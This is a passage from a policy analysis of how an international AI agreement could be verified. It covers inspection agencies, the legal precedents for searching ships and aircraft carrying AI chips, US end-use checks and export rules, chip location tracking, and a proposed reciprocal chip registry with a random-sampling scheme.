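Staffing may be difficult because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that Belfield expects the largest training sites to require by 2030. The harder problem is that an inspector who left for an AI company would bring knowledge of its competitors.

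The procedures would also become outdated quickly. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes on a cycle of six to 24 months. If an inspectorate's members had to approve every new method unanimously, its methods would soon fall behind the technology, so its technical staff would need authority to revise procedures within agreed limits.

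Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the most advanced models.
2. The institutes build an international network and share their results.
3. Governments agree on common safety standards at AI summits.
4. The agency checks companies' published commitments and tries out remote monitoring that does not reveal the content of computations.
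5. Its inspectors visit the largest data centres, perhaps checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone has tampered with the monitoring.

Physical inspection comes last because Belfield considers it a long-term goal, citing the IAEA's slow start. This order lets governments gain experience before they admit inspectors. But it is poorly suited to the fast-moving risks that make inspection attractive, because a thirteen-year delay would span at least six of the longest technical cycles that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe.

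To encourage states to join, Belfield would add a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ties nuclear exports to IAEA inspection. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A government that wanted the chips would have a continuing reason to admit inspectors, which the OPCW can't offer. This incentive would weaken as a country learned to make its own chips, though Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years if not decades from doing without foreign suppliers.

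Belfield discusses a rival proposal from Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies or buildings, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization reviews how states oversee aviation. Each state's own regulators would do most of the inspecting, so foreign inspectors would see fewer secrets. That could suit states that already trust one another's regulators, but the United States would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese regulator's word about a Chinese military data centre.

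Belfield doubts that China would join the agency. He expects American hostility, Chinese anger over export controls and fears of Chinese espionage to limit membership to US allies. The agency's inspectors could check whether those allies followed common rules, and might develop methods that a wider treaty could adopt later. They would have no right to enter data centres in China, and Beijing would have little reason to believe their reports on American ones.

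## Boarding and searching ships and aircraft: the law and the precedents

The agency Belfield proposes would have no right to enter a Chinese data centre, but many of the chips inside would have crossed a border. Customs officers search cargo every day, so a state that closed its data centres to inspectors might still accept searches of its imports. A foreign inspector's right to open a crate depends on where the crate is and, at sea, on the ship's flag.

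### Who may stop a ship at sea

Outside territorial waters, a merchant ship is normally subject only to the authority of its flag state, the state that registered it, so another country's navy needs that state's consent to board. CCDCOE's *Law of the sea* explains that this rule protects freedom of navigation. The rule appears in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). The United States never joined the convention, but lawyers widely regard it as a statement of customary law that binds every state.

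Article 110 of UNCLOS sets out the right of visit, which allows the crew of a warship to board a foreign merchant ship in exceptional cases. They must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, or that it has no nationality or really has the same nationality as the warship. None of these grounds concerns weapons or technology, so Article 110 does not allow a navy to board a ship just for carrying AI chips.

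The article's opening words, reproduced in IHRDA's case law collection, also allow interference with ships under "powers conferred by treaty". Two governments could therefore agree, without amending UNCLOS, to let each other board ships carrying chips. The agreement would cover only ships flying their own flags, unless other flag states joined.

A state at war may blockade its enemy's ports and stop neutral merchant ships to search for contraband, meaning goods bound for the enemy that could be useful in the fighting. The United States claimed this right against Iran in a notice of 16 April 2026, which JMIC (2026), an information centre for merchant shipping, passed on to shipowners. It claimed it could search suspect ships "regardless of location". The notice lists integrated circuits and computing systems as conditional contraband, which the navy may take when the circumstances suggest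 a military use. Lloyd's List describes the list as broad enough to amount to a total maritime embargo. The United States might already claim a right to seize AI chips bound for Iran. But this right exists only in war, so an agreement meant to keep two rivals at peace can't rely on it.

The UN Security Council can also authorise searches, as it did in 1990, when it let navies stop ships trading with Iraq and check their cargo. The Council might authorise searches of cargo bound for a third country that was breaking an AI agreement, but neither the United States nor China, which each have a veto, would vote for searches of its own cargo.

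### In port and at the airport

A ship that enters a port voluntarily comes under the law of the port state, whose customs officers can open its containers without asking the flag state. Similarly, Article 16 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, gives each member state the right to search other members' aircraft on landing or departure. Officials need no particular suspicion to search an aircraft, but they must not delay it unreasonably.

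Warships and state ships on non-commercial service are immune from search. The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, so it would not apply to chips carried on a military transport plane.

No navy or air force can board an aircraft in flight, and the Chicago Convention prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in the air. Air cargo can therefore be searched only at an airport.

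These powers belong to the state where the ship or aircraft is, which limits their value to a rival. American customs officers can search a plane from Taipei that lands in Los Angeles, and Chinese officers can search one that lands in Shanghai. Each government would most like to search at the other's airports, but neither can send its own officers there.

### Most AI hardware flies

More than two-thirds of AI-related trade by value went by air in 2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. These goods made up 53.5% of the value of all air trade but only 7% of its volume. They were worth about 15 times as much as the same volume of other air cargo, which is why companies pay to fly them. IATA's category includes servers, data storage and memory chips as well as AI chips. The share of AI chips that goes by air is probably higher, since they are among the most valuable items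 for their size, but IATA does not give it separately.

AI and semiconductor shipments filled Taipei's air cargo hub to capacity in July 2026, according to The Standard (2026). STAT Times' *Is AI boom redrawing the global air freight map* reports that even fully assembled racks now travel by air, along with cooling equipment and power systems.

If a packed server with eight chips weighs 170 kilograms and a large freighter carries 100 tonnes, one flight can bring about 4,700 chips, enough to pass the European threshold in a 90-day run. Twenty-two flights would supply the example cluster of 100,000 chips.

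Even a perfect system for boarding ships would miss most of the trade, which goes by air, and a buyer who expected searches at sea could fly the rest too. Boarding ships could not be the main check, but it would still be worth having, because without it a violator could switch to ships once the airports were under watch. The precedents at sea are useful mostly because they show how governments have got each other to accept a search.

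### Consent by treaty: slavers and weapons cargo

In the early nineteenth century, Britain began signing treaties under which each party's warships could search the other's merchant ships for slaves. The United States, which had gone to war with Britain in 1812 partly over British searches of American ships, refused to sign one until 1862. Britain had by far the larger navy and would have done most of the searching. Until the United States signed, slave traders could keep British officers off their ships by raising an American flag. It agreed during the Civil War because Washington wanted British goodwill and the Southern slave states had left the Senate.

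An AI agreement that relied on flag states would have the same weakness, because if one large registry stayed out, violators could use its flag. Searches for slaves are a more encouraging precedent. They once required a separate treaty with each country and are now one of the general exceptions in Article 110. But that change took most of a century, and by the end hardly any government wanted to defend the slave trade.

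The modern equivalent is a set of boarding agreements under the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), an American-led effort begun in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, the initiative has no secretariat, and a group of 21 participants coordinates its activities. Early critics doubted that anyone could measure its effect or sustain it without a formal framework, but successive American administrations have supported it.

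Liberia signed a boarding agreement with the United States in February 2004 and Panama followed in May. The two had the world's largest ship registries, with about 1,500 and nearly 5,000 oceangoing ships respectively, according to the Arms Control Association. A boarding works in four steps:

1. American officials suspect a ship under the partner's flag and ask the partner to confirm its nationality.
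2. They request permission to board and explain why they suspect the ship, as MarineLink notes of the Liberian agreement.
3. The flag state agrees or refuses. If it has not replied within two hours, its silence counts as consent.
4. If the boarding party finds what it was looking for, it may take steps to stop the shipment.

Liberia and Panama have the same right to ask to board American ships, although neither has much of a navy to use it with.

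The two-hour rule is well designed because the flag state keeps its right to refuse a search but cannot prevent one by delaying its reply. A similar clause in an AI agreement would be easy to draft, but it would have to name AI chips, because the agreements with Liberia and Panama cover only weapons of mass destruction, the means of delivering them and related materials.

Getting China to sign would be much harder. Liberia and Panama register ships for foreign owners and have little stake in the cargo, so they gave up almost nothing by consenting. In 2004 the Chinese government doubted that intercepting cargo in transit was legal or practical, and China was still not on the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024).

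### Consent in a crisis: Cuba, 1962

After the Soviet Union agreed in October 1962 to take its missiles out of Cuba, Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors onto the island to watch. The Soviet Union accepted a check at sea instead. Its ships carried the missiles home on deck, and their crews pulled back the covers so that the Americans could photograph and count them from ships and aircraft without having to go aboard.

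The American naval cordon around Cuba was still in place, so Moscow wanted Washington to believe the missiles had gone and cooperated with the check. Visual inspection also suited the cargo, because a medium-range missile is long enough to see from a passing aircraft and the Americans had a good idea of how many there should be. A photograph of a closed container would not show whether it held AI servers, so somebody would have to open it and read the chips' serial numbers.

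### Search by a third country: the Yinhe, 1993

In late July 1993, American intelligence agencies concluded that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Its planned stops were Hong Kong, Jakarta, Dammam in Saudi Arabia and finally Bandar Abbas in Iran, according to an American diplomat's oral history presented in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). The chemicals were supposedly thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make nerve gas. China denied the allegation.

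The *Yinhe* flew the Chinese flag and none of the grounds for a right of visit applied, so American warships and aircraft could follow it, but the United States had no legal right to board. American diplomats spent days trying to persuade Gulf states to let it dock for a search. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) called the eventual solution novel and complex. The ship was brought into Dammam, where Saudi Arabia had the authority to search it, and Saudi officials directed the search with American experts working alongside them.

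The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that China declared the Iran-bound cargo clean before the search was finished, and that for a time it was unclear whether the inspectors had looked into all 600 containers. On 4 September the three governments certified that the ship carried no such chemicals. The State Department accepted the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. The affair lasted about six weeks.

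The Chinese government had agreed to a search of its ship. After the search cleared the ship, Beijing demanded a formal apology and $13 million in damages. Washington called the incident "unfortunate" but did not formally apologise, as the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported.

Under Article 110 of UNCLOS, in *Part VII High Seas*, a ship boarded on suspicion is entitled to compensation for any loss or damage if the suspicions prove unfounded and it did nothing to justify them. An agreement on chip shipments could include a similar promise, which would reduce resentment over false alarms and make accusers more careful. Compensation would not restore the reputation of an intelligence service that had been publicly wrong, and fear of that damage may discourage accusations more than having to pay would.

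A second case within a year went much more smoothly. Inspectors in a Saudi port found banned chemicals in a cargo from China, and the Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China* reported no diplomatic confrontation. The newspaper stressed that the *Yinhe* had been a Chinese ship with a Chinese cargo. Two incidents don't prove much, but they suggest that Beijing objects most to searches of Chinese-flagged ships. If so, freight inspections would be easier to arrange on other countries' ships and planes than on Chinese ones.

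### Enemies on one team: the Black Sea, 2022–2023

The Black Sea Grain Initiative is the best example of two states at war inspecting cargo together. Russia's invasion stopped commercial shipping from Ukraine's Black Sea ports in February 2022. In July, Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye signed an agreement in Istanbul to let food exports resume. Teams with Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN members boarded ships near Istanbul on their way to and from the Ukrainian ports to check for unauthorised cargo and people.

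The system worked, but slowly. Inspectors completed 503 inspections between 1 August and 6 October 2022 (United Nations, 2022). The daily average rose from four in August to ten in September and 11 in early October, as the number of teams grew from two to four and sometimes five. Even so, about 120 ships were due for inspection by then, and outbound ships were waiting nine days on average. At 11 inspections a day, the teams would have needed another 11 days to clear the queue if no more ships had arrived. The UN's coordinator called inspection capacity the "single biggest challenge" (International Chamber of Shipping, *Black Sea Grain Initiative ‘exceeds expectations’ but challenges lie ahead*).

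Ukraine blamed Russia, saying that Russian inspectors had been deliberately taking longer over each ship since 14 October and that more than 165 vessels were stuck in the queue, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Ukraine calls on world to demand Russia stop artificial delays in inspections* (2022). It repeated the charge on 26 December, when 99 ships were waiting, some of them for over a month, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine accuses Russia of delaying inspections of ships under grain deal* (2022). In January, inspections of ships leaving with grain fell to 2.7 a day, the lowest rate since the agreement began, according to *Vessel inspections fall to lowest level in January* (2023).

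Ukraine was a party to the dispute. The UN had also reported nine-day waits a week before the alleged slowdown began, so Russian obstruction can't explain the whole queue. But the fall in the inspection rate while ships were still waiting is harder to explain by a shortage of inspectors. The evidence about how the scheme ended is clearer. Every party had to approve each ship, and the United Nations (2023) reported that none had been approved since 27 June 2023, although 29 had applied. Russia let the agreement lapse on 17 July, by which time ships had made 1,003 voyages from the ports.

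Ukraine and Russia each had a practical reason to accept the other's inspectors. Ukraine needed to sell its grain, and Russia wanted to be sure that the ships did not bring in weapons. Neither risked much by letting the other inspect a cargo of maize. Inspecting sealed servers carries a similarly low risk, because an inspector who checks serial numbers learns how many chips are being shipped but nothing about training methods.

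Delay would be a more serious problem for chips than for grain. A country racing to build data centres would gain by holding up its rival's hardware, and it could do so without refusing an inspection. The solution is a deadline after which the cargo can leave, whether or not the inspectors have finished. The PSI agreements treat a flag state's silence as consent, and a chip agreement could similarly treat an inspector's failure to finish on time as permission for the cargo to leave. Inspectors would then need enough staff to meet the deadline, since otherwise a shipper could avoid inspection by using a crowded airport.

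### American officers in Chinese ports

China has also let American officials work in its ports. Under the Container Security Initiative, which the United States started after the attacks of September 2001, American customs officers stationed abroad identify suspicious containers before they leave for the United States. China admitted these officers to Shanghai and Shenzhen in the 2000s. They could ask for a container to be checked, but Chinese customs officers operated the scanners and opened the containers.

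This is a modest precedent, but an unusual one because the officers came from a rival government and stayed. Beijing gained faster entry for its exports and revealed very little, since the cargo was on its way to American customs anyway. In an AI agreement, Washington worries about cargo going the other way, to China. The closest equivalent would station Chinese officers at the airports that chips leave from. The most important of these is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, so Taipei would have good reason to refuse and Washington to support that refusal.

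### Boarding without consent

The United States has recently shown that it can stop cargo at sea without seeking permission. In November 2025, American special forces reportedly boarded a ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka that was sailing from China to Iran, destroyed part of its cargo and let it continue. Ward's *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China* attributes this account to a Wall Street Journal report based on American officials. Like AI chips, the goods were reportedly dual-use. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) describes them as components such as spectrometers and gyroscopes.

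The sharpest legal dispute was over an oil tanker, the *Marinera*. The US Coast Guard tried to board it in December 2025, when it was called *Bella 1* and flew the flag of Guyana, although Guyana had removed it from its register. As the ship fled across the Atlantic, its crew painted a Russian flag on it and Russia registered it. American forces still seized it between Iceland and Scotland on 7 January 2026. The US and British governments called the ship stateless. Russia protested that no state may use force against ships registered in another state.

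McLaughlin (2026), in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, finds the seizure of the *Marinera* difficult to justify on the public evidence. UNCLOS requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has ruled that other states can't ignore a flag because they think the link is weak. A ship that uses two flags for convenience counts as stateless, but nobody has shown that the *Marinera* was doing this. McLaughlin allows that Britain's help may indicate a stronger legal basis than the public has seen. RUSI's *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent* (2026) adds that the law on changing flags during a pursuit is largely untested, and warns that other states may copy the seizure.

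The blockade of Iran has taken the practice much further. It began in April 2026, stopped in June during talks and resumed in July. The US military said that between July and late November it turned back 158 merchant ships and disabled six that refused to comply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. says it disabled merchant ship attempting to breach blockade on Iran* (2026). Some boardings took place far from Iran. In April, American forces boarded the tanker *Tifani* in the Bay of Bengal and called it stateless, although the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. forces board a sanctioned oil tanker in the Indian Ocean* (2026) described it as Botswana-flagged. The Maritime Executive's *US Boards Sanctioned Tanker in the Indian Ocean Linked to Iran* (2026) found that one shipping database listed its flag as unknown. Iran seized two container ships the following day, according to CBS News' *U.S. forces board another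 Iran-linked vessel*.

China's reaction was fairly restrained when the Americans seized an Iranian cargo ship that month. A former American ambassador said the ship had been carrying chemicals from China for missiles. A Chinese spokesman replied that the ship was foreign-flagged and that China opposed any "malicious association" with it, according to People's Daily Online's *China opposes malicious association after U.S. seizes ship in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). This is consistent with the two Saudi searches, when Beijing protested loudly only over its own ship.

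Force can keep chips from arriving, which may be all a blockading government wants. But forced boarding is a flawed way to check an agreement, because only the side that boards sees the cargo. After the November 2025 raid the goods no longer existed, so nobody, including China, could check American officials' claims about them. By contrast, Saudi officials opened the *Yinhe*'s containers with Chinese and American representatives present, and the United States accepted the result, although it was embarrassing. Seizures also make consent harder to obtain later. A government that has seen the United States declare ships stateless when convenient will want tight limits on any boarding right it agrees to, and may prefer not to agree to one.

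### The route that fits chips

Searching at airports and ports is the most promising approach, because the chips are there and states already have the legal power to search. An AI agreement could rely on these powers, but it would have to oblige states to use them when another party asks and to let an outsider observe.

Inside Retail Asia's *Asia's air cargo market is no longer defined by e-commerce* (2026) names Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam as growing centres for assembling AI servers bound for North America and Europe. If China suspected an American company of receiving undeclared servers through Malaysia, Malaysian customs officers would, under the agreement, open the consignment before departure and compare the serial numbers with the declared list while a Chinese observer or a neutral inspector watched. Malaysia would have the same role as Saudi Arabia in 1993. The United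 States could ask for the same check on cargo leaving for China. Checking at departure is better than checking on arrival, because China would learn little from an American report on American imports.

Transit countries would need a reason to take this on. They trade with both powers and would want to offend neither, which makes them acceptable hosts but may also make them reluctant to find anything. The observer is there partly to guard against that reluctance.

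A boarding clause like Liberia's could cover chips shipped by sea, with compensation for mistakes and a deadline for releasing the cargo. Government aircraft would need a separate rule, such as a promise not to carry AI chips without notice, but other states would find that promise hard to check.

Cargo searches miss chips that a country makes and installs at home, because those chips never cross a border. Washington would therefore learn less about China's computing from such searches as Chinese factories improved.

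## Inspecting AI chips in transit and after delivery

A search at an airport can confirm what is in a crate on the day it leaves, but the parties to an AI agreement would also want to know whether the chips reached the declared buyer and stayed there. The United States already sends officials abroad, including to China, to check this. Foreign officials have no equivalent right to inspect American data centres.

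### How an American end-use check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, makes most of these visits. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), an end-use check has five steps. First, analysts search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for a risky shipment. They then notify the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges a visit through the US embassy. The officer goes to the buyer's premises, looks for the goods and collects evidence. An analyst records the result and recommends a rating for a supervisor to approve. Finally, the analyst follows up on any bad result, for example by putting the buyer on a watch list.

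Each check receives one of three ratings. "Favourable" means that the buyer is using the goods as the licence requires, and "unfavourable" means that there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or the business could not be found. In 2022 and 2023 the bureau made 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus, of which 94 were unverified, more than twice the 38 that were unfavourable. An AI agreement would need a rule for checks that cannot be completed, such as the power-off rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

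Few people do this work. The bureau told the auditors that in those years it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, and two agents who travelled from the United States to help. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists two of the officers in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. In the 2025 fiscal year, the bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, and officers posted abroad made about 88% of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. If there were 11 officers, each would have made almost three checks a week. The bureau's 2026 budget request would have raised the number of officers to 30, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). Its 2027 request would add 40 more, according to Mondaq.

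The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives the number of checks that the bureau approved for China and Hong Kong on goods already shipped.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks approved | Share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 1 in 10,000 |

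The bureau fairly objected to a similar comparison in the Russian audit, since most American exports are harmless or outside its authority. The Chinese figures also do not show what share of AI chips the officers checked. But the auditors found problems with the checks themselves. Of 642 checks approved over five years, 99 were still open months or years later, and 23 of those had never taken place. Managers learned this only from the audit. In another 13 cases, the checks had bad results but analysts had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. The bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations but denied that its enforcement was inadequate, saying that end-use checks are only one part of it.

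### What China has allowed

American officers need the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce to visit a Chinese company. Former BIS officials say the ministry long obstructed the checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). In October 2022, the bureau threatened tighter restrictions on companies whose government did not allow a check within 60 days. By December its head, Alan Estevez, saw "better behavior", but warned that China's attitude had improved before and that this change might not last. The bureau had completed more than 130 checks in China under the new policy by January 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

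China has therefore let US officials into Chinese companies fairly often, and it became more willing when refusing threatened those companies' supplies. China could not put the same pressure on the United States, because American data centres do not depend on Chinese AI chips. US pressure will also weaken as China makes more of its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips, The Straits Times reported.

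### Chips in return for access

In 2024 the United States also created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which let approved operators of foreign data centres import AI chips without a licence for each shipment. In return, operators had to let American officials review their sites.

A January 2025 rule split the data-centre programme in two, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies from the United States and certain allies could use a single approval to build in most of the world, provided they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and those allied countries. Other companies could seek approval for named sites up to a set size. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, along with the whole data-centre programme. The older Validated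 End User programme for other exports remains, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The administration has also put some of the same conditions into individual deals. In May 2025 it agreed to large chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes its promise of "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for the licences. The public promise did not mention admitting inspectors, which would be a stronger requirement than reporting. Since November 2026, shipments to the Emirates have again needed a licence unless everyone involved has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

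Both arrangements suggest that commercial operators will accept foreign oversight when they can't get chips otherwise. They are weaker evidence that rivals would accept it, because the Gulf states are American partners and gave up little by letting the US government see how they used chips it could have denied them.

### Laboratory tests, trackers and location checks

Since January 2026, the United States has considered some sales of advanced chips to China case by case, if the exporter meets security, testing and production criteria, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). The H200 is the most powerful chip that China can buy this way. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as declared, which should prevent a seller from passing off a faster chip as a permitted one. After export, the laboratory has no further role and the United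 States relies on the Chinese buyer, which must screen its customers so that nobody on a US blacklist can use the chips remotely.

Trackers can show where chips go in transit. American authorities have reportedly hidden them in some server shipments that they thought smugglers might divert. A hidden tracker can help a criminal investigation, but finding one could wreck an agreement between rivals. Both sides could instead use openly declared trackers on crates, although these would be useless once someone unpacked the chips.

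Software can check a chip's location after installation by timing its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a trusted computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back. The chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, so it can't be in mainland China. An operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so tampering with the timing can only make the chip look farther away than it is. The method works only if the reply comes from the chip itself, so each chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

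Nvidia has developed location software that its customers can choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of location tracking in exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in 2026, and senators added a companion version to their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq (2026). In mid-November, senators were still considering proposals to track chips, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reported.

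### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, shows that a chip's location may reveal little about who controls it. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, the company began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm, and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

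American officials suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, according to the Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month, and the Justice Department took over the case.

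The two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang when they described the investigation in November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Press accounts of their statement do not give the number of chips. Singapore is still investigating whether someone falsely declared servers that passed through it to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is investigating too. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

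A complete count at every Megaspeed site, compared with Nvidia's sales records, could have shown whether chips were missing, but not who was using the rest. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, so a customer in China could have trained a model on its chips even if every chip was at its recorded location. The law on such rentals was unsettled at the time. In earlier guidance, BIS had said that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

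The case also shows how diplomacy can delay action after a check. Seventeen months passed between the visit and new restrictions on rentals. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If he was right, better inspectors would not have prevented the delay. The parties to an AI agreement would also be tempted to delay whenever a finding threatened other business between them, so they have good reason to agree on the consequences in advance.

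### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new restrictions in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and they took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send AI chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre operator that takes on such a customer later must get its own licence. Existing services have 90 days to comply.

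The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speeds assumed for the example cluster, 750 chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and take more than a year to reach the European threshold. Operators must add up the chips a customer uses across linked data centres, so splitting a job between connected sites does not avoid the rule.

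The US government will enforce the limit mostly through paperwork. Suppliers must get evidence that a data centre has checked who its customers are and who owns them. If the operator won't provide it, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Doubt counts against the operator, much as it does under the power-off rule, but here the operator loses access to future chips rather than having to shut down existing ones.

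The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the product, quantity, date and end user. These reports could be the start of a chip registry, but they do not have to include serial numbers, and only the US government receives them.

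WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for all of this. The bureau earlier supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation, but the bill has not become law. A successful court challenge could remove the customer checks and leave only the controls on shipping.

### China's objections

Beijing sees American tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to monitor or control a device) in the H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or "kill switches" for disabling them remotely, and argued that either would give hackers a way to attack its customers. It has also said it expects customers and partners to follow export controls strictly.

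No one has published proof of a backdoor, but Chinese officials had reason to worry because American lawmakers were openly proposing to make exported chips report their location. A government that suspects the chips have hidden functions will not be reassured by a promise that they contain only a harmless one. Software that users install voluntarily raises less alarm, but a violator would not install it.

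Chinese customs officers have also reportedly stepped up checks at major ports to stop smuggled Nvidia products and to enforce Beijing's advice that companies buy Chinese alternatives. These checks are meant to control imports, not to verify an agreement, but an agreement could give these officers and their American counterparts a common list to check against.

### A registry that both sides could check

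A reciprocal system could avoid most of the dispute over backdoors by relying on inspectors and seals outside the chip. It would cover chips for both American and Chinese data centres and would have four stages.

1. **Packaging.** Inspectors count finished chips at the plants that package them and enter each one's serial number and model in a registry. Each side holds a copy.
2. **Dispatch.** They close each crate with a numbered seal. Customs officers at the airport compare the seals with the registry and open a crate only if a seal is broken or missing, or if another party asks.
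3. **Delivery.** Inspectors at the data centre check the seals, read the serial numbers and record the new location.
4. **Later visits.** They check a random sample of the registered chips. Owners report every move, repair and disposal.

Inspectors at the packaging plant have to count the chips that fail testing as well as those that pass. Suppose a plant receives wafers carrying 60,000 chips, of which 45,000 pass. If inspectors count only the 45,000, the plant can write off some good chips as defective and sell them secretly. So they also need to count the 15,000 rejects, watch workers destroy them, and check that the two counts add up to 60,000. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in a similar way.

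Neutral inspectors would suit the packaging plants best, because much chip packaging takes place in Taiwan, which would probably refuse officials from Beijing. China would also have to open the plants that package its own AI chips, because cargo searches miss those chips. This would be a bigger concession than the current end-use checks, in which American officers visit Chinese buyers to look at American goods. The United States would also make a new concession by letting Chinese observers or neutral inspectors confirm deliveries to American companies.

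Inspectors can't rely on serial numbers alone, because they are too easy to copy. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* relays reports from 2024 that smugglers had passed spot checks by the server maker Super Micro, in some cases by putting copied serial numbers on other servers. The secret key that location checks also use is a better identifier. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and only the chip with the right key can return the correct answer. The inspector can do this on site with a device that both sides have examined, without connecting the chip to a foreign server. China would still have to trust that an American designer had not kept copies of the keys, so hard-to-copy physical marks would be a useful second check.

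### How many chips to sample

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction *m* of the registered chips is missing or swapped, and inspectors pick *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one bad entry is approximately

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*.

Suppose that the registry lists 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing or swapped. Checking 300 entries at random gives a 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one of the missing or swapped chips. The same sample would do almost as well for a million chips, because the chance of detection for a given sample size depends mainly on the share of chips missing or swapped, and hardly at all on the total.

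| Missing or swapped | Chance of finding one in a sample of 300 | Sample needed for 95% | What the missing chips could compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | Over 99.9% | 29 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
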